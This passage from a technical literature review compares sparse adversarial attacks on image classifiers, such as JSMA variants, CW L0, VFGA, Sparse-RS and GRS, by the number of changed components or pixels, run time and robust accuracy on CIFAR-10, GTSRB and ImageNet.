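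Gradient descent can't minimise the number of changed components, because that number stays the same whether a component changes by 0.2 or 0.3. As Combey and colleagues explain, Carlini and Wagner instead use their L2 attack, which gradient descent can optimise. They run it, restore the components that matter least to the misclassification, and repeat on the rest until the attack fails. Each round can readjust all the remaining changes, whereas JSMA never revisits a component it has saturated. But each round is a full optimisation, so the attack is slow.

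Combey and colleagues ran the original CW code on the first 100 CIFAR-10 images that their network classified correctly, with all nine wrong classes as targets. They report 1,000 adversarial images, but 100 images with nine targets each make 900, and the success rate of 99.89% is consistent with one failure in 900. The mean L0 for CW was 24.97, a third below TJSMA's 37.45 on the full test set. CW L0 took more than 90 minutes on a graphics processor to attack one image with all nine targets. WJSMA and TJSMA took 100 seconds, or 25 seconds in a batch, which made them at least 54 times as fast even without batching.

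At that speed, CW L0 would have needed about 17 months for the 8,381 test images on which TJSMA ran. Running TJSMA on the 100 images would have taken less than three hours, but the paper does not report its average L0 on them separately, so part of the gap of 12.5 may come from the choice of images. On the other hand, TJSMA's average leaves out the 3% of attempts that did not succeed within its limit of 112 components, while CW L0 had no such limit and failed only once.

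For the road signs of GTSRB, Combey and colleagues used an untargeted version of CW L0. It succeeded on 97.81% of the images with a mean L0 of 13.56, and took 260,751 seconds, or about three days. M-WJSMA was 41 times as fast and succeeded on 99.37%, but its mean L0 was 15.52, about two more components changed per image. If both rates refer to the same 960 images, CW L0 failed on 21 and M-WJSMA on six. These failures are unlikely to explain the gap in L0, because M-WJSMA would have had to fool all 21 images that CW L0 missed, with about 100 changes on each.

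More seriously, the L0 figures may not all use the same unit. Combey and colleagues define L0 as the number of changed components, but Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels. The 2020 paper doesn't say which count the CW code used or whether anyone converted it. If 24.97 and 13.56 are pixel counts, they could represent up to 75 and 41 components, and the saliency attacks might have changed fewer components than CW L0. The difference in speed doesn't depend on the unit.

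### Two attacks that the 2020 paper discusses but did not run

The one-pixel attack uses an evolutionary search to find a single pixel whose alteration changes the label. Combey and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it requires so much computation. They claim only that their attacks are evidently faster, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

SparseFool approximates the network's decision boundary near the image by a flat surface and looks for a sparse change that crosses it. Testing it would have meant rewriting it in TensorFlow, so Combey and colleagues compare published figures instead. SparseFool took 0.34 and 0.69 seconds per image on two CIFAR-10 networks, and NT-TJSMA took about 0.68 seconds per road sign. These times come from separate experiments on different datasets and networks, so they show only that the two attacks have similar running times.

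They also point out that WJSMA and TJSMA succeeded in more than 99.5% of attempts on their weaker LeNet-5, close to SparseFool's published rate on a similar network. WJSMA and TJSMA had the harder task because they had to reach a chosen class within a limit. But success rates this close to 100% can't show which attack is better, and the comparison leaves out how many components each one changed.

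### Random step sizes instead of probability weights

WJSMA and TJSMA are called "probabilistic" only because they use class probabilities as weights. They make the same choices every time they attack the same image on the same network. The stochastic attacks of Césaire and colleagues also use a fixed rule to choose which component to change, but they draw the size of the change at random, so two runs can produce different images.

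Their main attack, the voting folded Gaussian attack (VFGA), repeats three steps:

1. Find the best component to raise and the best component to lower.
2. Draw ten random increases for the first and ten random decreases for the second, and clip them to the valid range.
3. Run the network on all 20 candidate images, keep the one with the highest target probability, and remove its changed component from the search.

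The untargeted version keeps the candidate with the lowest probability for the true class. The random sizes follow a bell curve folded at zero, so all the draws for a component go in the same direction. With an ordinary bell curve, increases and decreases would cancel out on average, so the first derivative would drop out of the expected probability and the attack would have to compute second derivatives.

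The spread of the curve equals the component's remaining range, so about a third of the draws overshoot and end up at the limit. With ten draws, the chance that at least one does so is about 98%. VFGA therefore nearly always tries the full step that JSMA would take, along with several smaller ones, and chooses between them using the network's actual output, whereas JSMA relies on the derivative alone.

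Césaire and colleagues compared untargeted VFGA with four other attacks. The Brendel and Bethge attack follows the boundary between correctly and wrongly classified images to find the point nearest the original. GreedyFool uses a separately trained network to decide where changes will distort the image least. Sparse-RS is a random search over sets of pixels. The table gives the mean and median number of changed components on ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and Inception-v3 for ImageNet:

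| Attack | CIFAR-10, mean | CIFAR-10, median | ImageNet, mean | ImageNet, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brendel and Bethge | 8.33 | 8 | 43.96 | 37 |
| GreedyFool | not run | not run | 86.09 | 79 |
| VFGA | 17.03 | 11 | 198.25 | 64 |
| Sparse-RS | 29.79 | 30 | 297.12 | 300 |
| SparseFool | 36.48 | 9 | 348.16 | 167.5 |

These attacks succeeded on every image, except that SparseFool succeeded on 99.31% of the CIFAR-10 images. The Brendel and Bethge attack changed the fewest components, but it needed 1,927 passes through the network per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 99 for VFGA.

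Whether VFGA or Sparse-RS makes the sparser changes depends on whether we count components or pixels. On CIFAR-10, Sparse-RS had a fixed limit of 10 pixels and used nearly all of it, so it changed 29.79 components on average. VFGA changed 17.03, but these could lie in anything from 6 to 17 pixels, so it may have changed more pixels on average. On the hardest image, VFGA needed 285 components, which is at least 95 pixels, while Sparse-RS fooled the network on every image within its 10-pixel limit. VFGA has the lower component average because it stops as soon as the label changes, but Sparse-RS succeeds on more images when the limit is tight.

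The paper's only direct comparison with JSMA, WJSMA and TJSMA is the single ImageNet photograph described earlier. Its targeted CIFAR-10 results do not suggest that VFGA improves on TJSMA for small images. With one random target per image, VFGA changed a mean of 641 components on ResNet-18, with a median of 174. Drawing 100 sizes instead of ten reduced the mean to 154 and the median to 105. TJSMA reached 97% of its targets by changing at most 112 components, though on a different and less accurate network, which may have been easier to fool.

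### Attacks from 2024 to 2026

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) introduced a gradient attack limited to a fixed number of pixels. It stores the new colours separately from a mask that marks which pixels change. The mask takes continuous values, so the attack can adjust it by gradient steps, alternating with steps on the colours. If progress stalls, the attack draws a new mask. A projected version computes the colour gradient only for the pixels in the mask, and an unprojected version computes it for all pixels.

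σ-zero also uses gradients but has no fixed limit. It replaces the L0 count with a smooth approximation and minimises that directly, which avoids CW L0's rounds of removal. It counts components.

Sparse-RS needs no gradients. It keeps a set of changed pixels, swaps some of them for randomly chosen others, and sets each colour channel of a new pixel to its minimum or maximum at random. It keeps a swap only if the network's loss improves, and it swaps fewer pixels at a time as the run goes on.

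Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, use a smooth count that can work in either unit. If r_i is the change to component i and P is the set of components in one pixel, the two versions are

$$\sum_i \left(1 - e^{-r_i^2/2\sigma^2}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_P \left(1 - e^{-\sum_{i \in P} r_i^2/2\sigma^2}\right)$$

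An unchanged component adds zero to the first sum, and a clearly changed one adds almost 1 when σ is small. A pixel with three changed colours adds about 3 to the first sum but only about 1 to the second. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, attacks that minimised the number of changed components changed fewer components but more pixels than attacks that minimised the number of changed pixels.

#### The strongest attacks on a pixel budget

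*Sparse-AutoAttack*, the usual test for robustness to pixel changes, combines both versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS and counts a success if any of the three fools the network. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces a single attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), meant to replace the ensemble. GRS swaps pixels as Sparse-RS does, but uses the gradient to make promising swaps more likely and to choose the new colours. It keeps a swap only if the true loss improves.

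The table shows the percentage of all test images that the network still classifies correctly after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The Sparse-PGD column gives the better of its two versions. "Robust" networks were adversarially trained against the kind of change named in brackets.

| Network | Pixels allowed | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
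| CIFAR-10, standard ResNet-18 | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet-18 (L∞) | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 23.3 |
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet-18 (L2) | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 26.9 |
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet-18 (sparse) | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 | 85.8 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT-S12 (L∞) | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 37.2 |

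GRS was at least as strong as the best single member of the ensemble in 17 of the 18 main settings. It was significantly stronger than the whole ensemble in eight settings and significantly weaker in one, the L2-robust network in the third row. These results come from the paper that proposes GRS. Sparse-PGD is stronger than Sparse-RS on some networks and weaker on others.

σ-zero's numbers look worse than they would on a component budget. Five pixels contain 15 components, but if σ-zero changes 12 components in 12 different pixels, it fails the five-pixel test. A JSMA variant that treats colours separately would have the same disadvantage.

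#### What the recent tests imply for saliency attacks

The attack most similar to JSMA in the GRS tests is GreedyPixel, which changes pixels one at a time in an order set by the gradient at the original image. With five pixels on the standard CIFAR-10 network, it left 61.1% of the images correctly classified, about ten times as many as GRS did. This doesn't show how JSMA would do, because JSMA recomputes its derivatives after every change.

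The GRS paper also measured how well gradients predict the effect of a full pixel change. For each colour in a pixel, it multiplied the gradient by the remaining range in the better direction for the attack, then added the three results to get the pixel's score. Combey and colleagues derived TJSMA from a similar quantity. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual gain was only 0.11 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, and zero on the standard one (1 would mean the same order). On two robust ImageNet networks, changing the top-ranked pixels strengthened the correct prediction on average, although the gradient predicted that it would weaken it.

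These results count against any attack that follows the gradient and keeps every change, as JSMA does. When GRS accepted every proposed swap, it left 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points more CIFAR-10 images correctly classified. However, the correlations come from images that had resisted up to 1,000 search steps, after most of the easy gains had been made. The gradient may be a better guide early in the search, when JSMA makes most of its changes.

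*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* cites JSMA but doesn't test it or any of its variants. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) doesn't test them either. It attacks networks that label every pixel of an image, and its baselines include both versions of Sparse-PGD. Heshmati and colleagues also run no JSMA variant, and use JSMA's saliency map only to measure how much of another attack's change falls on influential parts of the image.

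No one has measured how TJSMA or M-WJSMA ranks against Sparse-PGD, σ-zero, Sparse-RS and GRS. The older results can't settle this because the networks differ and the number of changed components doesn't determine the number of changed pixels. Each CIFAR-10 pixel has three colour components, so TJSMA's average of 37.45 components could mean anywhere from about 13 to 37 pixels. Only the altered images would show how many of them stay within a limit of 20 pixels.
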